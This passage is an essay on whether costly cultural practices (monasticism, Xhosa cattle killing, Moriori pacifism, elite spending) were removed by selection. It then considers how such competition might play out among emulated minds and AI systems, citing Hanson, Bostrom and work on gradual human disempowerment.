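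Migration can also slow the process. A New Guinea clan typically disappeared when it lost a war and its members scattered to live with relatives elsewhere. If these refugees kept their old customs, they would have carried the losing practice into the winning clans. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, think newcomers mostly conform, partly because their hosts punish people who don't. In that case a defeat can remove a custom while most of its followers survive and have children, which is quite different from the mechanism Hanson has in mind.

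Richerson and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 1995 study, also concede that the New Guinea data show little about which practices helped clans win. They find a clearer case in southern Sudan, where the Nuer expanded rapidly at the expense of the Dinka in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Both peoples kept cattle, and a groom's family gave cattle to the bride's. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly argued that the Nuer's rules for these payments helped them maintain larger tribes, which could send more men to fight. On Kelly's account, the Nuer asked for more cattle than the Dinka did, so competition seems to have favoured the more expensive marriage custom. The cattle passed between families instead of being consumed, which may be why the Nuer could sustain the larger payments.

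Turchin himself objects that although clans often disappeared in New Guinea, whole language groups rarely did, and the island still has more than 1,000 languages. If all Mae Enga clans held the same kind of expensive ceremony, wars between them could not remove it, because the winners held it too. This seems to me the most important limit on the New Guinea estimate, because most of the costly practices we have looked at were shared across a whole religion or region.

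Languages give a rough idea of how much more slowly whole peoples are replaced than clans. According to Zhang and Mace, people spoke an estimated 12,000 to 20,000 languages before farming spread, and speak about 6,000 now. Over 10,000 years, this is a net loss of 0.2% to 0.3% per generation. New languages were also forming, so the true extinction rate was higher, but many losses are recent and due to colonisation. Practices shared by a whole people may therefore have been far safer from competition than practices that differed from clan to clan.

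### Rich and poor families in England

Selection between families can happen without war, and historians can measure part of it in England. Clark and Hamilton (2006), in *Survival of the Richest*, used records of men's wealth at death to test whether richer men left more surviving children. In their data for 1585 to 1638, among men who made wills, the richest left twice as many children as the poorest. The population was growing slowly, so many children of rich fathers must have ended up poorer than their parents.

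The effect of wealth was smaller than this suggests. If the richest men had a hundred times as much wealth as the poorest, each doubling of wealth went with about 11% more surviving children. The national estimates for England imply 8% to 16% faster growth per generation for each doubling of income. But incomes usually differ less than wealth does. If the richest men's incomes were only ten times the poorest men's, each doubling of income went with about 23% more surviving children. This would support the earlier suspicion that national figures understate the pressure on individual families.

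Expensive elite tastes could have spread even though they reduced the number of children a rich man had, provided the rich still left more surviving children than everybody else. Suppose the rich are 5% of a stable population and leave twice as many surviving children as everybody else. Nearly 10% of the next generation have rich parents, but only about half of them can stay rich themselves. If the rest still want the fine clothes and memorial masses they grew up with, those tastes spread to lower classes, among people who can hardly afford them.

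Based on the two figures above, a rich man who spent a fifth of his income on a chapel might have had 3% to 7% fewer children than an equally rich man who did not. Competition would then slowly have favoured thriftier rich families, while the rich as a class still had more descendants than the poor. Testing this would require comparing families with the same wealth but different tastes, which *Survival of the Richest* does not do. Clark and Hamilton also relied on wills, which record children but not whether those children had children.

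The results look different in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England* (de la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf, 2019), which accounts for people who never married and couples who had no children, two groups that were more common among elites. The working paper reports that the lower classes reproduced at the same rate as elites, and that many elite members died without descendants. In the published version, the middle class had more descendants than either the rich or the poor.

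The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Men who made wills included prosperous farmers and traders, whom de la Croix and colleagues might put in the middle class. Clark and Hamilton's comparison could therefore reflect much of the same middle-class advantage. At the very top of society, staying single to keep an estate together, as in Boone's Portuguese noble houses, could easily have outweighed the advantage of money.

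If de la Croix and colleagues are right, the elite had no reproductive advantage that would spread their tastes to lower classes. Those tastes could still last if newcomers kept adopting them, as monasteries lasted by recruiting. When a lord died childless, a merchant might buy the estate, learn to hunt and pay for a family tomb. Thriftier habits had helped the merchant rise, but his grandchildren might be as extravagant as the lord.

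### Four practices that ended or shrank

The next four cases show different ways a costly practice can end. All four are sudden endings, the kind that chroniclers record, so they are not a representative sample.

| Practice | Main cost | What ended or reduced it | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa cattle killing, 1856–57 | Cattle and grain, then famine | The prophecies failed and food ran out | Not on that scale |
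| Moriori ban on killing, tested in 1835 | No armed defence against invaders | Conquest killed or enslaved its holders | Survivors never abandoned it |
| Tang monasteries, 845 | Untaxed land, labour and celibacy | Imperial decree | Yes, from 846 |
| English monasteries, 1536–40 | Land rents and celibacy | Royal seizure | Briefly in the 1550s, then after 1790 |

The Xhosa of southern Africa were already losing land to British colonists when a teenage girl, Nongqawuse, said she had met men who had died long before. As Peires recounts in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, they told her that the dead would rise if people slaughtered all their cattle. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) puts the number slaughtered at 300,000 to 400,000. People destroyed their grain too, and about 40,000 died in the famine that followed. These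 figures are rough, and according to South African History Online's *Cattle Killing Movement*, most of the surviving evidence comes from colonial archives.

Killing the cattle made more sense at the time than it does in hindsight. A lung disease had killed over 100,000 cattle since 1854. Peires explains that many Xhosa thought witchcraft had contaminated the herds, so they had to kill the tainted animals to protect the healthy ones they expected to rise. Some of the slaughtered cattle would have died anyway, so the killing caused a slightly smaller loss than the total number slaughtered.

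The Xhosa cattle-killing is the closest of the four cases to selection acting directly on a belief. A minority of Xhosa refused to kill their cattle and should have been better placed to survive. If 30% of believers and 10% of unbelievers had died, the ratio of believers to unbelievers would have fallen by 22% in about a year, as much as in two or three generations of the earlier celibacy example. But believers blamed the failed prophecies on the unbelievers and attacked their cattle and gardens, which must have narrowed the difference in survival. Nobody seems to have counted deaths separately for believers and unbelievers.

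The movement stopped because believers had no more cattle to kill and the dead had not risen, so even a large difference in deaths would not explain its end. The colonial government then used the famine to take land and recruit labourers, which affected the Xhosa whatever they had believed. The catastrophe ended cattle killing on this scale, but many Xhosa families still slaughter smaller numbers for their ancestors at funerals and other ceremonies.

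The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, 767 kilometres from mainland New Zealand (Davis and Solomon, in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia). Hundreds of years ago, after violent conflict on the islands, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua banned killing. For a small population with no outside enemies, this may have been a very good rule. It saved lives, and people who didn't fear their neighbours could spend more time getting food.

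In 1835 two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived in the Chatham Islands in search of land. According to Te Ara, the Moriori outnumbered them almost two to one but decided to keep Nunuku's Law and not fight. The invaders killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* attributes the later decline to disease and demoralisation, and reports that only 101 Moriori remained by 1862. If the Moriori numbered about 1,700 before the invasion, their population fell by 94% in roughly one generation.

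That is far stronger selection than any of the earlier estimates for celibacy or feasting, but the ban doesn't account for all of it. The invaders had muskets, and armed tribes on the mainland had lost wars to enemies with more muskets, so the Moriori might have lost even if they had fought. Introduced diseases would also have killed many Moriori whether or not they fought, as they killed many of the invaders. Still, the Moriori outnumbered the invaders, and refusing to fight probably led to more Moriori deaths.

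The ban survived the conquest. TheCollector's *How Moriori Peacekeepers Survived a Forgotten Māori Invasion* says the Moriori remained committed to it in the following decades. National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures* reports that the community has since rebuilt, and that a settlement of its claims against the New Zealand government took legal effect in 2022. Colonial rule and then a modern state protected the survivors from further attack, so the ban that had nearly destroyed the Moriori no longer exposed them to the same danger.

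### Monasteries and the state

By the ninth century, Buddhist monasteries were a serious drain on the revenue of China's Tang dynasty (618–907). UC San Diego (2013) repeats an estimate that untaxable monasteries held about 40% of the land. That is probably too high, but even a quarter of the land would have worried a government that needed money for its armies. Emperor Wuzong attacked Buddhism partly for money and partly because he favoured Daoism, a rival religion.

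In 842 Emperor Wuzong of Tang ordered monks and nuns under 50 to return to ordinary life, marry, have children and pay taxes. In 845 he closed nearly all the monasteries. *Clash and Collapse* reports that 265,000 monks and nuns were returned to lay life. Buddhistdoor Global gives 26,500, which looks like it is missing a digit, and adds that 150,000 slaves were removed from monastic estates. If China had 50 million people, the larger number of monks and nuns was about 0.5% of the population. In the earlier model, celibacy at that level would make the population only 1.4% smaller, so taxes and land mattered more to the state than the missing births.

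In a speech from 824, the official Li Deyu gave a reason why families had sent so many sons to monasteries. He complained that in Sizhou, a prefecture in eastern China, a household with three sons would send one to avoid forced labour and exempt its property from tax. *Clash and Collapse* quotes him as warning that the emperor would lose 60,000 labourers in the region. Li was an enemy of Buddhism and had reason to exaggerate. But if he was even partly right, monastic vows benefited households while depriving the state of labour and tax. Selection between families could therefore have favoured the practice even while competition between states favoured stopping it.

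Wuzong died in 846, and his successor soon allowed monasteries to reopen. By 1021, under a later dynasty, officials counted about 460,000 monks and nuns, more than Wuzong had expelled. The families who supplied the monks had remained, as they later did in Gansu, and the custom of entering a monastery recovered, as it had after two earlier persecutions. But some schools of thought may never have recovered, and scholars of China commonly treat 845 as a lasting rupture in Chinese Buddhism.

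In England, Henry VIII's government closed more than 800 religious houses between 1536 and 1540. They housed about 12,000 monks, canons, friars and nuns, or roughly 0.4% of the population. The government wanted the land, and the Crown soon began selling it, largely to pay for wars against France and Scotland. The government was plainly not trying to raise the birth rate, because English law forbade former monks to marry until 1549.

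This was a competitive motive, but it reduced spending on costly practices less than it appears to have. Many of the buyers were gentry and courtiers, who used the rents to support their own households and sometimes turned monastic buildings into country houses. Part of the surplus therefore moved from one costly practice to another without feeding more peasants or soldiers.

Queen Mary reopened a few religious houses in the 1550s, and Elizabeth I closed them again. English Catholic women then joined convents in France and the Low Countries, where their government couldn't reach them. Convents began to return to England in the 1790s, when nuns fled the French Revolution, and by 1900 England had several times as many nuns as in 1530. By then the country was well above subsistence, so this revival fits Hanson's view that wealth lets costly values survive. China's revival came while most people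 were still poor, so it is harder to explain this way.

### How much of this was selection?

Monasticism in China and England had always relied on recruits, so the monks' childlessness did not cause its disappearance in either country. Over the five years of the English closures, even a selection coefficient of 0.09 against families that gave up sons would have reduced the odds of the custom by less than 2%. Selection between families would have taken centuries to produce the change that a few officials' decisions brought about, and their successors could reverse those decisions just as quickly.

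A defender of the dream-time argument could reply that selection acted on states. If kingdoms that seized monastic wealth conquered those that didn't, kings who spared monasteries would eventually disappear, whatever reasons the other kings had for closing them. But Spain and France kept their monasteries for some 250 years after the English closures and were still among the strongest powers in Europe. The expense may have been a disadvantage, but it wasn't large enough to ruin them, perhaps because their kings could tax the church without abolishing it.

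The conquest of the Chatham Islands is a better example of selection between groups, because the invaded people's values affected how they responded. The seizure of Xhosa land is a less clear example, because British colonists were already taking it before 1856 and would probably have continued without the cattle killing. The killing made the conquest faster and easier, but a custom of careful herding would have done little to protect the Xhosa from the British army.

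Deliberate reform differs again, because people can give up a custom before it leaves anyone with fewer descendants. The Kyrgyz villagers agreed to limit weddings in order to save money. Such reforms can produce the result the dream-time argument predicts, but only if people notice the cost and agree to act. They can also remove useful practices, or leave in place harmful ones that people sincerely value.

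### Isolation and shared burdens

Isolation protected the Moriori ban on killing. The ban worked for centuries while the nearest potential invaders were hundreds of kilometres away, but failed within weeks after invaders arrived. Rapa Nui's statue builders were also far from any rival who could have taken their land. These cases fit the model in which a society with fewer people or fighters survives only where larger rivals can't easily reach it.

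Terrain can have the same effect on a larger scale. Turchin contrasts rugged regions such as New Guinea and the Caucasus, where many small language groups survive, with open grassland such as the Eurasian steppe, where one people after another spread over thousands of kilometres. Tibet's mountains, high altitude and powerful foreign patrons may have helped it support so many monks. Mass monasticism ended there after the Chinese army arrived in the 1950s, not because Tibetan families had gradually stopped sending their sons.

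A practice can survive intense competition if all the strong competitors have it. Medieval Europe had both monasteries and cathedrals, though its kingdoms were in contact and often at war. England and France fought repeatedly while both spent heavily on churches, and a shared burden gives neither side much advantage. If two kingdoms each devote 2% of their labour to churches, either would benefit from abolishing them, but war can't favour a church-free kingdom until one exists. The same applies to New Guinea clans that hold the same feasts.

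This protection should fail when a rival arrives who doesn't share the practice. Viking raiders attacked English monasteries from 793, attracted by treasure that monks couldn't defend. By the late ninth century, monastic life had largely collapsed in the north and east of England, where many Danes settled. Yet the settlers converted to Christianity within a few generations, and in the eleventh century the Danish king Cnut conquered England and gave generously to its monasteries.

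## Whether the historical result carries over to digital minds and AI

Hanson gives his fullest account of a competitive future in *The Age of Em* (2016). An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, which remembers that person's life and can do the same work. Once the hardware is cheap, an employer who needs a million engineers can copy one good engineer a million times. Hanson therefore expects wages to fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. He also expects that most ems would work for most of their waking hours, and that most would be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people.

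Ems at subsistence would not go hungry, since a simulated banquet takes almost no computing power to run. The same is true of a simulated cathedral, so monuments could be nearly free. Long festivals and contemplative lives would be luxuries, because an hour off work takes about as much computing power as an hour at work and earns nothing.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom had already reached the same conclusion about incomes. Uploads, his word for ems, need no childhood and could double in number within days. A government that guaranteed every new copy a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

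The two forecasts differ over what kind of mind would survive. Hanson assumes that engineers will be able to copy a brain long before they can redesign one, so ems keep the human need for sleep, friends and rest. Bostrom considers what happens if redesign becomes possible. Uploads might hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and eventually to decide how they should live. Cheaper workers would displace uploads who preferred to do these things themselves. In his worst case, no conscious beings are left. In a milder one, the workers are conscious but do only monotonous labour, because jokes, love and sport no longer help anyone to multiply.

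### Would display still pay?

Some costly practices may have lasted because they impressed other people. Bostrom considers whether the same motive could save play and art in the future, but doubts it. Much display in nature attracts mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Auditors might be able to inspect a mind directly, much as lenders now read bank statements instead of looking at a borrower's watch. Even the displays that survived might be worth little in themselves, like those at the potlatches of the Kwakiutl in north-western America, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of property.

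The ability to inspect minds directly would undermine the best explanation for some of the customs described earlier. A commune that could read a recruit's intentions would not need years of fasting to keep out freeloaders. Status contests would be harder to replace, because guests may know exactly how rich a host is and still think less of him for serving a poor dinner.

People may also misunderstand why they enjoy such things. Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that we tend to see our dress, food and music as matters of taste and overlook how they show off wealth or loyalty. If he is right, many pleasures that people value for their own sake depend on an audience, and selection could remove them once the audience had an easier way to judge wealth or loyalty.

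### Hanson on cultural drift

In recent years Hanson has written mostly about what he calls cultural drift, a culture's tendency to develop harmful habits when selection is too weak to correct them. In *Dreamtime Drift*, he connects cultural drift to the 2009 essay and wonders how he came so close to the idea without seeing it.

Hanson sets out the theory in *Our Big Oops*. A population of cultures stays adaptive if there are many different ones and the bad ones fail quickly. It also helps if circumstances change slowly and people seldom change their customs on purpose. Hanson thinks all of this held in 1700. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and its population had been doubling only about once in a thousand years. War, famine and disease were common, and neighbours quickly replaced any culture that became maladaptive. Since then, nation states have merged the peasant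 cultures into a few hundred national ones, and the world's elites have come to share a single culture. Wealth and peace let failing cultures survive, the economy doubles in under twenty years, and people admire activists who change customs.

Selection may have been stronger in 1700 than it is now, but it was still slow, so "quickly" seems too strong. At the rates typical of New Guinea clans, a harmful practice would have taken at least 600 to 1,000 years to become rare. By then, on Hanson's figures, circumstances would have changed about as much as they ever did in the farming era.

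Hanson has two partial answers to the objection that the past was full of costly practices. The first is that these practices did little damage. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes his 2009 essay, which describes earlier behaviour as adaptive, with "mostly harmless delusions". That fits church building, which probably took 1% to 3% of labour in its busiest region. It is harder to apply to Tibet, where monasteries may have taken up to a quarter of the men, unless the monks' families gained from it.

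His second answer concerns scale. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with the podcaster Ivan, he describes peasant cultures as villages of about a thousand people, whose rulers taxed them but cared little how they lived. He mentions cities and perhaps Christianity as exceptions. A more recent post on Overcoming Bias suggests that selection of norms often worked badly inside large farming empires, which rose and fell about every 300 years. In *Civs Rot*, he argues that culture decays when a civilisation is rich and united, and recovers when it is poor and divided.

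These exceptions cover most of the best counterexamples, including the pyramids, the cathedrals and the monasteries of Tang China. They also account for much of Assadi's point that many features of the world religions lasted without any obvious competitive advantage, since a huge religion has few rivals of its own size. But with these exceptions, much less of the past supports the original argument. Strong selection would have applied mainly to customs that differed from village to village, and expensive weddings and funerals were common to whole regions.

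Hanson's forecast has changed too. He told Ivan that the Amish, now about 400,000 people, could dominate the world in a couple of centuries if they kept doubling every twenty years. At that rate they would number about 410 million after 200 years and 3.3 billion after 260. He expects such groups to grow rich, form a new shared culture and drift as well. In October 2026 Hanson wrote that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. On this view, sheltered periods like ours could keep returning.

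### The conditions compared

The table compares the conditions that affected selection in farming societies with those that ems or other AI systems might face.

| Condition | Farming societies | Ems and other AI | Likely effect on costly values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | About 25 years | Days to months | Much faster removal |
| Accuracy of copying | Children often differ from their parents | Nearly exact at first | Faster removal of inherited values |
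| Variety among competitors | Many villages, few large religions | Perhaps few original minds | Protection for values that all share |
| Isolation | Oceans and mountains | Little on Earth, much in space | Depends on who the competitors are |
| Fixed human needs | Everyone has to eat and rest | Ems keep some of them, other AI may not | Less protection for rest and play |
| Security of property | Endowments often lasted for centuries | Unknown | Possibly lasting protection |

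The change in generation time is the easiest to calculate. The earlier odds calculation covered 120 human generations, or 3,000 years. If a population of copies replaced itself every month, 120 generations would take ten years.

| Loss of descendants per generation (s) | Odds remaining after 120 generations | Time to halve the odds, 25-year generations | Time to halve the odds, one-month generations |
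|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 1,720 years | 5.7 years |
| 5% | 0.2% | 340 years | 13.5 months |
| 10% | 0.0003% | 160 years | 6.6 months |

This speed-up assumes the same s per generation, which is unlikely. In the English estimates, a family that gave up luxuries worth a tenth of its resources gained only about 1% to 2% more descendants per generation, because people turned extra income into children slowly. Ems could turn it into copies directly. Suppose an em's hardware lasts a month, and a month's wages just pay for its replacement. A group of ems that spends a tenth of its wages on festivals can replace only 90% of its members, so s is 0.1. But s could be close to zero if rested ems worked better, or if the law limited how many copies anyone could make.

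Shorter generations also leave less time for conversion to renew a value. In the earlier example, a value with an s of 0.1 held steady at 5% of the population because half a percent of other people adopted it in each 25-year generation. If generations shrank to a month and people kept converting at the same rate per year, the value would settle at about 0.02%. It would stay at 5% only if conversion sped up as much as reproduction did. This might happen among ems that ran much faster than human brains, since they could also talk and change their minds faster.

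### Copies, cultures and distance

An em's copy begins with all of the original's values, whereas human children do not always share their parents' values. Bostrom notes that engineers could also check the copy against the original before running it. Accurate copying would make selection on inherited values more reliable, but it would also preserve a costly value indefinitely if everyone in the population had it.

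Bostrom assumes that at least some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to do so. If one upload in a million were of this type and had a 10% advantage per generation, their descendants would make up half the population after about 131 generations. That would take about 3,300 years with human generations and eleven years with monthly ones. Even a population of identical copies could change later, because minds learn, pick up new ideas and install new abilities with effects nobody predicted.

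Hanson now doubts that poverty alone would restore adaptive behaviour, a large change from his 2009 view. In the interview, he still expects the number of AIs to grow until their wages reach subsistence, which would strengthen selection. But he thinks AIs will take their values from human culture, and so may be no more varied than we are. They might also inherit our taste for changing culture on purpose, in a world that changes even faster. *Our Big Oops* adds that AI would strengthen selection among cultures only if AIs were free to develop their own cultures. Efforts to keep AI values close to human ones would prevent this.

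Low wages would still put pressure on anything that individuals can vary for themselves. An em that took long holidays would lose its job to a copy that did not, whatever culture the two shared. A day of rest that the whole society enforced would be safer, as medieval holy days were. Competition might therefore remove private leisure within a few years but leave a compulsory sabbath in place, at least until a society without one appeared.

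Distance used to delay such encounters, as it did for the Moriori, but a company can put a new AI system to work anywhere with a network connection. Hanson expects our distant descendants to live in more fragmented worlds than ours, presumably spread across space. A colony fifty light years from a hostile neighbour would be safe from conquest for at least fifty years after the neighbour decided to attack. But fifty years is 600 generations if each lasts a month, which is ample time for competition within the colony to remove whatever its founders hoped to protect.

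### Institutions that no longer need people

A medieval lord could ignore nearly everything his peasants wanted except food, because he needed them alive to pay rent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human needs partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot run without human work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems can do all this work better, firms and governments that keep using people will lose to those that switch to AI.

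Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue. Such a state depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. The same thing could happen elsewhere without any AI system plotting against anyone. Each firm or ministry could replace its staff with AI for sensible local reasons, and the systems could do exactly as they were told.

The historical evidence supports a modest version of this claim. Pre-industrial elites depended on human labour and kept most workers alive, but left them little of the surplus. Labourers did better when they were scarce, as in England after the Black Death. Copying digital workers cheaply would have the opposite effect, because employers could always add another worker.

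Human needs also limited how much harm a belief could do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that cultures that badly harmed their followers usually disappeared when their communities failed. The Xhosa cattle killing ended when the cattle were gone and famine had begun. An ideology that AI systems could spread and maintain by themselves would not run out of followers this way, however many people it hurt.

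People with costly values could benefit in one way if the government did not need their work or taxes. Emperor Wuzong closed China's monasteries partly because he wanted their members to work and pay taxes. A government that got its revenue from machines would not have this reason to disturb monks. But it would also lose a reason to keep them fed, so they would depend on its goodwill or their own property.

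Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich and human culture flourishes, while most of the economy serves other purposes. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America today, which have better tools than ever for making and sharing their art but little influence on the states around them. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Both outcomes assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption, although governments could still choose to interrupt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds the same assumption throughout this kind of scenario.

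### Owners who could go on paying

The most hopeful reply is that people with secure property could keep paying for whatever they value, as abbots and landlords did. Hanson defends a version of this. In *The Age of Em*, humans can no longer earn a living by working, but those who own land or shares grow rich as the em economy expands. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argued that we should care more about whether robots share our laws than whether they share our values, because robots would need property rights to deal with each other and might hesitate to weaken those rights by robbing us.

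Carl Shulman, who has worked with Bostrom, made a related argument about settling space in 2012. He argued that people who wanted to fill the universe with happy lives could expand almost as fast as rivals who cared only about expanding, because they could put nearly everything into growth at first and enjoy the results later.

Suppose the economy doubles every month, and one owner spends 5% of their wealth after each doubling while everyone else reinvests everything. After two years, the owner's share of the economy has fallen to 29% of what it was, but the owner is nearly five million times richer. People with costly values can thus hold a shrinking share of the economy while spending more on those values every month. Once growth stops, their share need not shrink any further. An owner who spends only the income from a fixed piece of land can keep the land forever, however much competitors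 save.

Bostrom discusses this reply in *The Future of Human Evolution* and gives three reasons for doubt. Powerful competitors could seize property openly or persuade governments to change the law in their favour. Owners or their heirs may stop caring about what the property was meant to support. And if many people want play and art to survive in the distant future, each may leave the funding to others, so that nobody provides it. He adds that even perfectly enforced property rights would protect only what people already owned, while the most efficient competitors claimed the rest of the universe.

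The first two objections have some historical support. Monasteries in England and China kept large estates for centuries, then lost them within a few years to rulers who wanted the money. If the chance of such a seizure is 0.2% a year, an endowment has an even chance of lasting 350 years. If politics sped up as much as reproduction does in the monthly example, that period would shrink to fourteen months. Politics might not speed up that much, and better monitoring could make theft harder, but an owner who thought at human speed would have little time to notice a threat and respond.

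The second objection may be easier to meet. The founder of a medieval abbey had to trust successors to respect his wishes, whereas an upload could stay alive and carry out its own. Bostrom also suggests that uploads could give trusted friends, or a copy of themselves, the power to undo any change of character that the original would have rejected.

Some holders of costly values might survive even a war over property. Bostrom points out that the two sides would probably not split neatly into those who valued leisure and those who did not. Each side would want allies, and minds that could prove they were permanently committed might bargain for lasting protection from the winners. He would rather secure that protection without a war, by creating a "singleton", a world order with one final decision-maker. It could tax the most ruthlessly efficient ways of living and subsidise the others. A single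 country could not do this for long, because less generous rivals would outgrow it, and it might cut back as soon as it foresaw this.

A singleton is an extreme case of the strong central control that Hanson exempted from his argument in 2009. Bostrom warns that it might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Farming kings who spent too much on tombs had to fear neighbours who spent the same revenue on soldiers. A world ruler would have no such rivals and could keep building monuments for as long as resources lasted.
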